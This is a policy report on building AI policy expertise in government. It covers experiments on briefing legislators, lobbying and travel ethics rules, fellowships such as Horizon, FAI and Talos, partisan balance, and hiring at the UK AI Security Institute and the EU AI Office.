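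Congress's Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995, after the new Republican majority ended its funding. Supporters of the closure said its reports often arrived too late to inform the bills they concerned and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. Defenders replied that it provided independent advice at little cost.

The GAO's science and technology team now shares the work of assessing technology for Congress with other bodies. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and staff and publishes background reports, and the National Academies run longer expert studies. An aide can get a good answer from any of them, but none is dedicated solely to this work and overseen by a board of legislators.

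Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it. A permanent office would keep its knowledge when aides left, and could teach their replacements each January. But the old complaint about delay would apply even more to AI, because a report on AI models that took 18 months would describe systems that most people had stopped using. A revived office would have to spend much of its time on short briefings and do a few long studies on questions that change slowly, such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

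### What the experiments found

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran the main experiment on how to interest legislators in AI. They worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email nearly all US state legislators, about 7,300 people. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar that December (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

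Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The rest served as the control and only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of message came in two versions, one framing AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics.

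Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control and stories by 34 per cent. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, not better. In both parties, the two frames also did equally well.

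These are relative increases, so their importance depends on how many legislators engaged with the control message. If 100 in every thousand did, stories would add 34 more. If only ten did, stories would add three or four. Either could be worthwhile for an email that costs almost nothing, but in the second case nearly all legislators would still not engage.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislators with the least help are harder to interest, which makes them difficult to reach. These two results are less certain than the main ones, because legislatures' staffing was not randomly assigned.

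Clicks don't measure whether anyone understood the fact sheet, remembered it or voted differently, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. The control message contained little about AI, so part of the effect may be only that people click more when there is something to read. Legislators have also heard far more about AI since 2021, and an email on the subject no longer stands out.

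Another experiment shows that an office's reply to an email may mean little more than that the office answers its mail. Cornell researchers sent about 7,000 state legislators more than 32,000 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Offices replied to 17.3 per cent of the emails written by people and 15.4 per cent of those written by GPT-3, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023).

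The closest thing to a test of teaching comes from outside AI. The political scientist Adam Zelizer spent a couple of years working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and randomly varied which information each received. He then looked at whether their positions on the bills changed, which is much closer than counting clicks to measuring what a teacher wants to know.

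In *Legislating while Learning*, a study of how legislators learn from staff and each other, Zelizer (2018) found that they take cues from well-informed colleagues, so a briefing can also affect people who did not attend. This gives AI training programs a reason to choose participants whom many others consult. Rutgers (2024) has been exploring a similar idea with state legislators trained in science or engineering, whose colleagues often trust them on technical matters. A legislator who changes position after a briefing does not necessarily understand the issue better, since a persuasive but misleading briefing could have the same effect.

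The hosts of the AI courses described here do not appear to have published any test of what officials knew before and after. Stanford HAI (2023) judged that its boot camp had helped staff think critically about AI, but that is the host's own opinion. The certificate participants receive shows only that they completed the course.

### Where teaching becomes lobbying

Under American tax rules, a charity is lobbying a legislator directly if it refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. A speaker who argues for an hour that chip export controls are a mistake, without mentioning a bill, may not meet that definition. So staff need to know who is teaching them as well as whether the session legally counts as lobbying.

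In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of a technology trade group, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. The trade group and its members were lobbying for a federal law to override state AI rules.

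Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The trade group praised it. The draft ran to 269 pages, so nearly all of it must predate the trip. But the companies had three days with the aides just before the bill appeared, and those meetings could still affect how the aides treat later amendments.

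House rules on private travel are meant to limit this kind of access. A sponsor that employs or retains a lobbyist can generally offer only one day of activities and one night's lodging. Other private sponsors, and private universities even if they employ lobbyists, can offer four days within the country or seven abroad, according to a summary by the House Ethics Committee (2026). Staff have to ask for the committee's approval at least 30 days before they travel.

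Stanford's three days therefore fit within the rules. The Austin trip presumably did too, if the committee treated the ITI Institute as having no lobbyist of its own. If so, a trade group limited to one-day trips for aides could add two or three days by setting up a separate nonprofit. Congress could close this gap by counting the lobbyists of a sponsor's parent organization.

Public universities face almost no limits on the travel they provide. Congress treats it as government travel, so their lobbyists can help plan a trip, the trip can be any length, and the ethics committees don't have to approve it, according to a guide by the American Council on Education (2026). The University of California at Berkeley could therefore offer a two-week course that Stanford could not.

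The rules on food are stricter than many hosts expect. The House Ethics Committee treats pizza and sandwiches as meals, which staff can't accept under the exception for light refreshments. Staff also can't use that exception in a one-on-one meeting with a lobbyist. There are other exceptions for larger events, which organisers should check before ordering food.

| | Stanford boot camp | ITI Institute's Austin trip | Advocacy group's visit to a House office |
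|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3 days | 3 days | An hour or less |
| Teachers | Mostly academics | Technology executives and lobbyists | The group's own staff |
| What the host wants | More public money for academic research | A federal law that overrides state AI rules | Support for its preferred policy |
| House limit | 4 days | 4 days if the sponsor has no lobbyist, otherwise 1 | No travel involved, but restrictions on free food |

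An advocacy group usually has the most obvious aim and the least time with its audience. An aide can judge its visit fairly easily, because the aide knows what the visitor wants and can call an opponent the next day. A university's interests are easier to overlook. The hosts of the 2026 boot camp argued in their welcome note that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research, which would benefit Stanford.

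Company leaders also took part at Stanford. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke at the main dinner, and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who chairs the board of Google's parent company, appeared on the last evening. The speakers also included Deborah Raji, the researcher who had warned in 2023 against letting existential risk crowd out other harms from AI. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, an automated news summary, reported that a charitable foundation had paid most of the cost of an earlier boot camp and that the policy division took no corporate money. If that still holds, the companies didn't choose the timetable, although they supplied speakers.

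The best practical test of whether an organiser wants to teach is probably who controls the timetable. The organiser can let someone with no stake in the outcome choose the speakers, and can also invite the strongest critic of the host's position and tell participants who paid for the event. A company can do this too, though few would pay for their critics to attend.

Teachers with no lobbyists may also find it easier to get access to some offices. *Stephen Miller clamps down on lobbyist meetings for White House staff* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Miller, the new White House chief of staff, restricted staff meetings with lobbyists.

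### How an organiser can tell whether teaching worked

The number of bills that former students work on is an unreliable measure of a course's effect. Four founding members of the new House caucus, including Obernolte, had each sent an aide to Stanford's three-day boot camp three months before the caucus launched. Stanford could present the caucus as a result of the boot camp, but those offices probably sent someone because their members already cared about AI. Stanford's claim would be as doubtful as the claim that three days in Austin produced a 269-page bill.

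Judging a course by the bills that follow it would also miss much of its effect. According to the Rutgers slides, policymakers use research more often as a source of ideas than to settle a particular decision. An aide who learns that a good test score can hide a dangerous weakness may use that idea for years without anyone tracing it to the course.

An organiser can measure understanding directly. Before the course, each applicant could spend 15 minutes reading a short report on an AI model's test results and writing a note to their boss about what the tests did not establish. Three months after the course, all of them would do the same with a different report, and graders would score both notes without knowing who had attended.

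Participants might improve because of the news or their ordinary work, so the organiser needs a comparison group to measure the course's effect. A course with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and offer the rest a place the next year. The lottery should select offices rather than individuals, because aides in the same office will share what they learn.

The organiser would learn little from a single year. If applicants' scores typically vary by about ten points, comparing 27 people in the course with 27 on the waiting list could reliably detect only an improvement of about eight points or more, which is a lot to expect from three days. Combining four years of results would lower that minimum to about four points. NCSL or a federal training programme could enrol enough people to get an answer much sooner.

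The organiser should contact everyone again after a year to find out who still works on AI and in which office. They should also ask for one example of something each participant did differently, such as a question for a hearing or a change to a definition, which they can often confirm with a colleague or in the document. The organiser can also ask participants which side they took on a bill the host cares about. If nearly all of them moved towards the host's position, an outsider should review the timetable before the course runs again.

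## Political balance in the AI policy workforce

When control of the House changes, committees lose much of what their staff have learned about AI. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, and Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The majority hires most committee staff, so many Republican aides will lose their jobs and Democratic chairs will choose most of the replacements.

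A hypothetical committee has 12 professional staff, eight for the Republican majority and four for the Democratic minority. If the Democrats win control, they hire four more people in January and the Republicans let four go. A talent programme that had worked only with Republicans would have nobody to offer for the four vacancies, and might have a few alumni looking for work.

Until January 2029, President Trump's appointees will run the agencies that control chip exports and test AI models. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The change therefore doesn't put Democrats in charge of AI policy, and a fellow who can work with only one party will be of limited use in the next Congress.

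### What is known about recruits' politics

Nobody appears to have counted how many people in AI policy support each party. The best-known figure, reported by Forlini, comes from a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70 per cent leaned left. Another 4.5 per cent leaned right, about 12 per cent placed themselves in the centre and 7 per cent called themselves libertarian. If Horizon had drawn its latest class of 35 at random from those respondents, it would have one or two right-leaning fellows.

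That should worry anyone running a programme that recruits mainly through effective altruist networks, but the survey sampled effective altruists, not AI policy workers. Respondents chose to take part, live in many countries and mostly do other work. Many people in AI policy have never been involved in effective altruism. The survey also asked about left and right, which don't correspond exactly to American parties.

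In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence that Republican offices were willing to take Horizon's fellows, but it doesn't show that Horizon favours Republicans, since a fair coin tossed 15 times would come up heads nine or more times about 30% of the time. The count also leaves out fellows at agencies and think tanks, and a fellow may not share the party of their office.

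Some conservatives in the field are sure that it leans left. One of them, the psychology professor geoffreymiller (2025), wrote in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* that most people in AI safety advocacy lean left and were ignoring potential allies on the right. He is probably right about advocacy, but he gave no figures, and advocates are only part of the workforce.

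Programmes could produce better figures with little effort. Each could publish the party of its congressional hosts every year, and could include a question about politics in any anonymous survey of applicants and fellows about AI risk. If conservatives were scarce even among applicants, the programme would need to advertise in other places.

### A fellowship for conservatives

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2025 as a six-week course (FAI, *Quarterly Update Q3 2025*, 2025). The second class, which finished in early 2026, had 20 fellows and lasted eight weeks (FAI, *Quarterly Update Q1 2026*, 2026). Another 20 took part in the summer of 2026. FAI has since renamed the course the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship and has closed applications for a winter 2027 class.

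Each week, fellows attend a 90-minute session over lunch or dinner at FAI's office on Capitol Hill and do up to an hour of reading. Each fellow also writes a short policy memo or completes a similar project, with a mentor's help, and presents it to the group. The retreat runs from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon, and FAI strictly enforces attendance.

The sessions begin with an overview of the technology, then cover national security, energy, competition with China, jobs, and the effects of AI on children and families. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lists speakers including Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Alexei Bulazel, who is responsible for cyber policy at the National Security Council. Catastrophic risk is not a listed topic, though the national security session may cover some of it. FAI has addressed the subject elsewhere. Samuel Hammond, its chief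 economist and one of the course's speakers, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government must act quickly to monitor what frontier AI systems can do.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* names 38 people from the first two classes, with their jobs.

| Where they work | People |
|---|---|
| Personal offices of Republican members of Congress | 9 |
| Congressional committees | 6 |
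| White House, federal agencies and the Federal Reserve | 6 |
| Think tanks | 10 |
| Elsewhere, including companies and a state legislature | 7 |

Five of the nine personal offices are in the Senate, including those of Josh Hawley, a prominent Republican critic of AI companies, and Todd Young, who also hosted a Horizon fellow in 2023. Three of the committee staff work for Senate Commerce, which hired a Horizon fellow full time. The two programmes therefore reach some of the same offices, one by teaching existing staff and the other, Horizon, by placing fellows.

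January's change of majority directly threatens few of these alumni's jobs. The list has only three people on House committees. One was an intern, and another, Charlie Mlcek, has since moved to a member's personal office. The four in House members' personal offices can stay as long as their members do, but they will have less say over which bills advance.

The list shows who takes the course, but it isn't evidence of the course's effect, because most people admitted to a part-time programme already have jobs. FAI's best evidence of an effect is that two fellows from the first class took AI roles at the White House within months. They may have been about to get those roles anyway, but an introduction that sped up even one such appointment would justify considerable spending on networking events.

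FAI also wants to place more people from the centre-right. It supervises a research stream at MATS, a training programme known mainly for AI safety research. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists seven sample projects, including "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". This is a project idea for research fellows, not a placement service, and FAI has published no placement numbers beyond the two White House jobs.

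FAI's work with Horizon is further along. Their joint AI Policy Leadership Network started in early 2026 with almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. FAI can vouch for the network to conservatives who distrust Horizon's donors, and Horizon has years of experience matching people with offices.

In November 2025, the America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to President Trump, announced a three-year, $10 million initiative on AI policy and workforce development. The institute's AI campaign director, Shea Throckmorton, took FAI's course that winter.

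The nearest Democratic counterpart, the American Innovation Policy Forum, is newer. Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched it in July 2026 to work out a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported that the forum's fellows would start briefing lawmakers in the autumn, drawing on listening sessions around the country. A council of former senior officials advises the fellows. The forum resembles a think tank more than a course, so Democratic aides have no obvious equivalent of FAI's eight-week programme.

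### The attacks on effective altruism

In mid-September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, a senior official there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump adviser David Sacks included groups linked to the movement in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

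A memo circulated in the White House claiming that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it, and that it also attacked the movement over veganism, abortion and concern for shrimp. The memo's main target was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says he isn't part of the movement. The White House and its allies also thought Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals". A recruit could therefore face suspicion over their views on AI, their friends or a past job with a Democrat, and may never learn which counted against them.

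These attacks were made in posts, interviews and a memo, and did not set hiring rules. The clearest sign that a person's background can lose them a job came five months earlier, and it concerned a past employer rather than ties to a movement. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its AI testing centre, then replaced him within days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A department official gave a vaguer account to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

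Burns's case suggests that political staff check the backgrounds of candidates for senior AI posts and can overrule the department that chose them. It is weak evidence of how an agency would treat a junior analyst who once attended an effective altruism conference, because Burns was up for a prominent job while the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic.

The effective altruism label may not help with Democrats either. One Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. In October, Gyauch-Lewis attacked the movement from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), calling it a justification for rich technologists to hoard wealth. In November, the movement was still trying to answer charges of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism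 wants to tell its own story* (2026).

A recruit with this background should describe the work plainly, including who paid for it, rather than try to hide it, because an office can find old blog posts in minutes. The recruit should also have a reference from someone the office trusts, ideally a former Republican employer if the office is Republican. Horizon fellows with no connection to effective altruism need an answer ready too, because anyone who looks up Horizon will find that its first funding came from Open Philanthropy.

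Candidates for political posts in this administration face the most risk, since a president's staff can reject them for almost any reason. Career civil servants have more protection, although the subject could come up in the application essay about advancing the president's priorities. The risk will vary among think tanks and Democratic offices. Someone with several options might apply to think tanks and Democratic offices first, and try the executive branch when it is less hostile.

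### How far Congress has split

Political balance matters more now than it did a few years ago, when the parties nearly agreed about AI. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 members from each party to an AI task force, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur of the news site NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills, and found much less agreement. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of either party took the other side's view.

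Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. She asked every member to check their category, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many after their worried press staff called. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive, not mixed. The database also covers fewer than half of all members, and those who haven't said anything about AI may hold weaker views. The split is probably real, but the percentages probably overstate it.

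People who share a general view of AI can also differ on specific policies. A Republican who wants more data centres may still support strict export controls, and a Democrat who worries about jobs may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. The parties still vote together on narrower questions. The House passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, by 409 votes to 2. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan from House Republicans that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill against the theft of American AI models in 2026, with technical help from an FAI researcher.

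The draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the most ambitious bipartisan effort so far. Besides requiring audits and limiting state laws, it would give the government's AI testing centre $100 million, ten times its present budget. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) had recommended more money for the centre, and its *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that the draft's structure resembles a proposal by Dean Ball, an FAI fellow. The resemblance doesn't prove that Ball's proposal influenced the bill, but Trahan was evidently willing to support a draft similar to one from a right-leaning think tank.

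Some of the fiercest opposition to the draft came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group that wants AI regulation. It ran advertisements against Trahan over the limits on state laws. Leicht argues in *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on political money, that such campaigns discourage politicians from trying new compromises. He liked the draft and has written papers with FAI, so he isn't neutral, but the worry is reasonable. An aide who helps negotiate the next joint bill will need to understand the objections of both parties and of several groups that belong to neither.

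### One programme, two programmes or one party

A single nonpartisan programme, as Horizon aims to be, can adapt when control of Congress changes. If Democrats win a chamber, for example, it can introduce candidates to the new committee chairs in January while its fellows in Republican offices stay in place. Fellows from both parties also train together and may later call each other when their bosses need a cosponsor.

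Horizon's fellows all share its reputation. If the White House decided that Horizon belonged to the "AI-doom pipeline", that would hurt every fellow, whatever their politics. A conservative who has heard that a programme is run by and for effective altruists may also never apply, however fair the selectors are.

Running a separate programme for each party deals with both problems. Conservative aides may speak more freely among conservatives, and a scandal at one programme would not shut down the other. A second course adds little cost, because most of the cost of a fellowship is salary, which stays the same per fellow whether there are one or two courses.

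But people taught only by their own side may learn a caricature of the other. Speakers may also be tempted to win over one audience by attacking someone else. The professor who complained that safety advocates neglected the right told the National Conservatism conference that superintelligent AI would ruin work, marriage and religion. He also attacked AI developers and rationalists, a community with a long interest in AI risk. One commenter on the published text objected that the speech demonised much of the AI safety community, so conservatives persuaded by it would discount the people who knew most about the subject. The professor replied that moral stigma was the main way to stop reckless development. A party's own programme can avoid such caricatures by inviting a serious opponent to at least one session. FAI, for example, could invite a Democratic committee lawyer.

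Some strategists would rather work mainly with Democrats. According to Leicht, who rejects their view, they argue that Democrats will drive technology regulation and that no Democrat can win a majority against labour unions and child safety groups, so money and people should go where those groups already are. The NOTUS figures give this some support, since Democrats are much more likely to want new rules.

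A one-party programme is still the weakest of the three strategies for a talent pipeline. It loses much of its access whenever its party loses, and its alumni can't deliver the last few Senate votes. It also makes AI safety look like one party's cause, which gives the other party a reason to oppose it. A donor who expects the decisive choices in 2027 or 2028 can't avoid these problems by backing the winning party, because Republicans will run the executive branch in those years and Democrats will control the House.

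New money could push the field towards one party even if nobody intends it. Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and many of them want to influence policy. He warns that their money will flow to the few advocacy groups ready to take it, and that a small cluster of similar groups is easy to attack. Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, lost a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat despite $19 million in support, after another well-funded group opposed him. Leicht thinks fights like this scare politicians away from the subject. He would spread the money across many organisations, each able to address a different political camp.

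His argument is about campaigns, but fellowships could attract the same suspicion. If one donor pays for both an advertisement attacking a congresswoman and the adviser in the next office, her staff will reasonably wonder what the adviser is there to do. A programme can refuse money from groups that run campaign advertisements and ask its large donors to disclose their political giving. FAI's links to political advocacy have made this suspicion harder to dispel since March 2026, when it launched a separate advocacy arm, FAI Action. Wary Democrats may not care that the two are legally distinct.

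Separate recruitment and introductory courses for each party, with shared placement staff and some joint sessions, would probably work best. FAI and Horizon have already built part of this. The largest gap is on the Democratic side, where a short course for aides could be running by the spring, soon after the new committee staff start work.

Funders could also help the Republicans who lose committee posts in January. Some of them have spent years learning how AI bills work, and AI companies may well offer them jobs. A two-year post at a think tank would keep them in public policy until January 2029, when the House could change hands again.

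## Programmes in London, Brussels and other capitals

British civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, so a talent programme in London has less need than one in Washington to build ties with every party. It also has fewer placements to offer, because ministers bring in only a few political advisers each and departments fill most other posts themselves with publicly paid staff. In Brussels, the European Commission hires through examinations and contracts, and normally takes only EU citizens. A programme modelled on Horizon, in which donors pay for an adviser inside a legislature or ministry, would struggle in either city.

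### Getting hired in London

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious British employer for someone who understands advanced AI models. It is part of the science department and tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, but it has no regulatory power. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has £360 million in government backing.

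In August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. So most jobs there are in policy, operations and strategy. But staff in those teams often come from the prime minister's office, the national security agencies or other departments, so outside applicants compete with people who already work in government.

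By law, the British civil service appoints people on merit after fair and open competition. Many departments also expect interview answers to follow the STAR order (situation, task, action, result), and an outsider who gives a good example in the wrong order can score badly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) follows civil service rules but doesn't insist on that format, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for policy and operations jobs send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. Technical applicants also write a short statement and take one or two skills tests.

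The AI Security Institute pays technical staff well above the usual civil service rates. In September 2026, its advertisement *Misuse Red Team* offered £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers who try to break the safeguards on AI models. At the lowest grade, £39,850 of the total is base salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". At the highest, the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. Policy staff presumably don't get this allowance, so their pay should be closer to the base salaries.

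Even with the allowance, AISI can't match what AI companies pay, and many of its staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars. But it pays more than some other British research bodies. The Alan Turing Institute, which works on data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 in June 2026 for a two-year post that required eligibility for the highest level of security clearance.

### Nationality and residence in Britain

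For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. For other jobs, it applies the civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status, among others. A Kenyan or Indian lawyer therefore meets the nationality rule for a policy post, though they would still need permission to work in Britain, but a German lawyer who moved to London last year probably doesn't meet it.

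Clearance then excludes many recent arrivals. The two lower levels of vetting, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a repost of an AISI advertisement for work on chemical and biological risks, says that Developed Vetting is largely restricted to British nationals. Someone new to Britain may therefore have to wait years before it is worth applying, whereas an American candidate mostly waits for investigators to finish their work.

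Not every post needs this. The red team asks only for a criminal record check and basic security screening before the first day, though it strongly prefers people eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check. Among applicants from abroad, a machine learning researcher can therefore start at AISI much sooner than a policy specialist who needs to read intelligence reports.

### British research fellowships

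Most of the British feeder programmes teach research. GovAI's three-month fellowships take people early in their careers and established professionals new to the field, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024). Pivotal runs a research fellowship in London, and Arcadia Impact organises part-time research projects on AI governance. ERA, in Cambridge, supports fellows working on technical or policy questions.

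A fellow who then wants to work at AISI applies in open competition. A British programme therefore has less control than Horizon does over where its fellows work, and is less accountable for it.

ERA has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 who work on the risks of advanced AI, including three at AISI and four at GovAI. The list is a selection of successes and isn't fully up to date. For example, it still has Claire Dennis at GovAI, while a profile on the same page has her at Microsoft. The list shows that some fellows go from Cambridge to AISI, but not how often.

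### Five ways into the EU institutions

Permanent EU officials usually enter through competitions run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). The 2026 competition for graduates was the first in seven years. Applicants needed a degree in any subject and two official EU languages, one at an advanced level and the other at upper intermediate (Informa Giovani, 2026). They did not need work experience.

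Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *EPSO exam*, reported in February that more than 50,000 people would probably enter the AD5 graduate competition and about 3 per cent would succeed. In fact 174,727 applied, 45 per cent of them from Italy, according to EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026). There are 1,490 places (Table.Media, *Administrator competition*, 2026), so fewer than one in a hundred applicants can succeed. Successful candidates join a reserve list from which the institutions may hire. Pay explains some of the interest. Basic pay at this grade started at €5,453 a month in a 2023 notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and was exempt from national tax. Even so, the low odds make the competition a poor basis for planning a career in AI policy.

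Contract agent posts are a more realistic option for newcomers. These posts are fixed-term, and candidates take a multiple-choice test and attend interviews. Temporary agents do more specialised or senior work and apply directly to the institution for a particular job. EPSO's *Staff categories* recommends the contract route to people early in their careers and the temporary route to experts.

Seconded national experts are officials on loan from a public administration, usually that of a member state. Their home employer normally keeps paying their salary, much as in an American IPA assignment. An outsider can't apply for these posts directly, but could join a ministry at home and ask for a secondment a few years later. A national government is therefore a sensible first employer for someone who eventually wants to work in Brussels.

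The European Parliament comes closest to Congress. By its own count, about 2,000 accredited parliamentary assistants work directly for its 720 members, or nearly three each. Members choose their own assistants and indicate their grades, although the higher grades require a degree or equivalent experience. *Traineeships and study visits with Members in the premises of the EP* (2024) also allows members to offer traineeships to people from outside the EU who meet the visa rules. This is one of the few ways for them to work inside an EU institution.

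The usual requirement to know two official EU languages is easier to meet than it looks, because English still counts as one. A Pole with good English qualifies, but an Irish applicant who speaks only English doesn't. The citizenship requirement is much harder to get around. An American who has studied the AI Act for years can't become a contract agent enforcing it, though they can advise a Brussels think tank on it.

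### The AI Office as an employer

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview company staff and cut a firm off from the EU market.

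Press reports give different figures for the AI Office's size because they count different units. The whole office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply described in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The often-quoted figure of 36, from Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, covers only the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together. This figure is the best measure of how many people work on enforcement.

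In July the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 more contract agent posts in those two units during 2027, if the budget allows. The call covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Lawyers need a master's degree and two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years'. Technology specialists can come from many backgrounds, including security, forecasting and social science. Contracts initially last one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total.

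No stage of the procedure guarantees a job. Candidates had to register in EPSO's database and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, the AI Office searches the forms for the best-matched candidates, who may then sit the test or have an interview. A good candidate could hear back within weeks or wait until the end of 2027.

The AI Office has struggled to hire as fast as it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) then reported plans for another 53. By the following summer the office still had only a little over 140 staff. The gap is large, although some of the planned posts may have depended on changes to the law and some recruits may have replaced people who left.

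Senior posts took even longer to fill. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser after more than 100 days. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, but both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had chosen Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

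Transformer found several causes. Recently advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. That is good pay in Brussels, especially with the low tax on EU staff, but far less than AI companies offer. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Commission also wants staff from all 27 member states. It has no quotas but particularly encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden (European Commission, 2026). A good candidate from one of those countries may have a slight advantage.

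Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units need at least 200 people. Even if nobody leaves and the Commission fills every post it has advertised, the units will have about 111. In principle, there is plenty of demand for trained people, but a training programme can't fund more posts at the Commission or speed up an examination. Talent programmes in Brussels would help most by finding qualified Europeans early and getting them through the paperwork.

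### The Talos Fellowship

The Talos Fellowship is the closest European counterpart to Horizon. It began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which was open only to EU citizens and aimed at effective altruists, according to *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. Talos Network, which runs the fellowship, now describes its purpose as launching European policy careers, with a focus on the safe deployment of advanced AI. It still strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the most important jobs are open only to them.

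Applicants first submit a CV and short essays. Those who pass do a 90-minute test task and a 30-minute automated interview, then speak to a member of the Talos team. Organisations considering them for a placement may also interview them. Fellows who are not accepted for a placement can still do the rest of the programme.

The training starts with eight weeks of online reading and guest speakers. Fellows study the risks of advanced AI and compare regulation in the EU, the United States and China. They also cover subjects that an American course might skip, such as the EU's laws on online platforms and its plans to build more computing capacity. Each fellow writes a policy brief for publication. The group then spends a week in Brussels, with workshops and role-playing exercises. Many fellows go on to a paid placement of four to six months.

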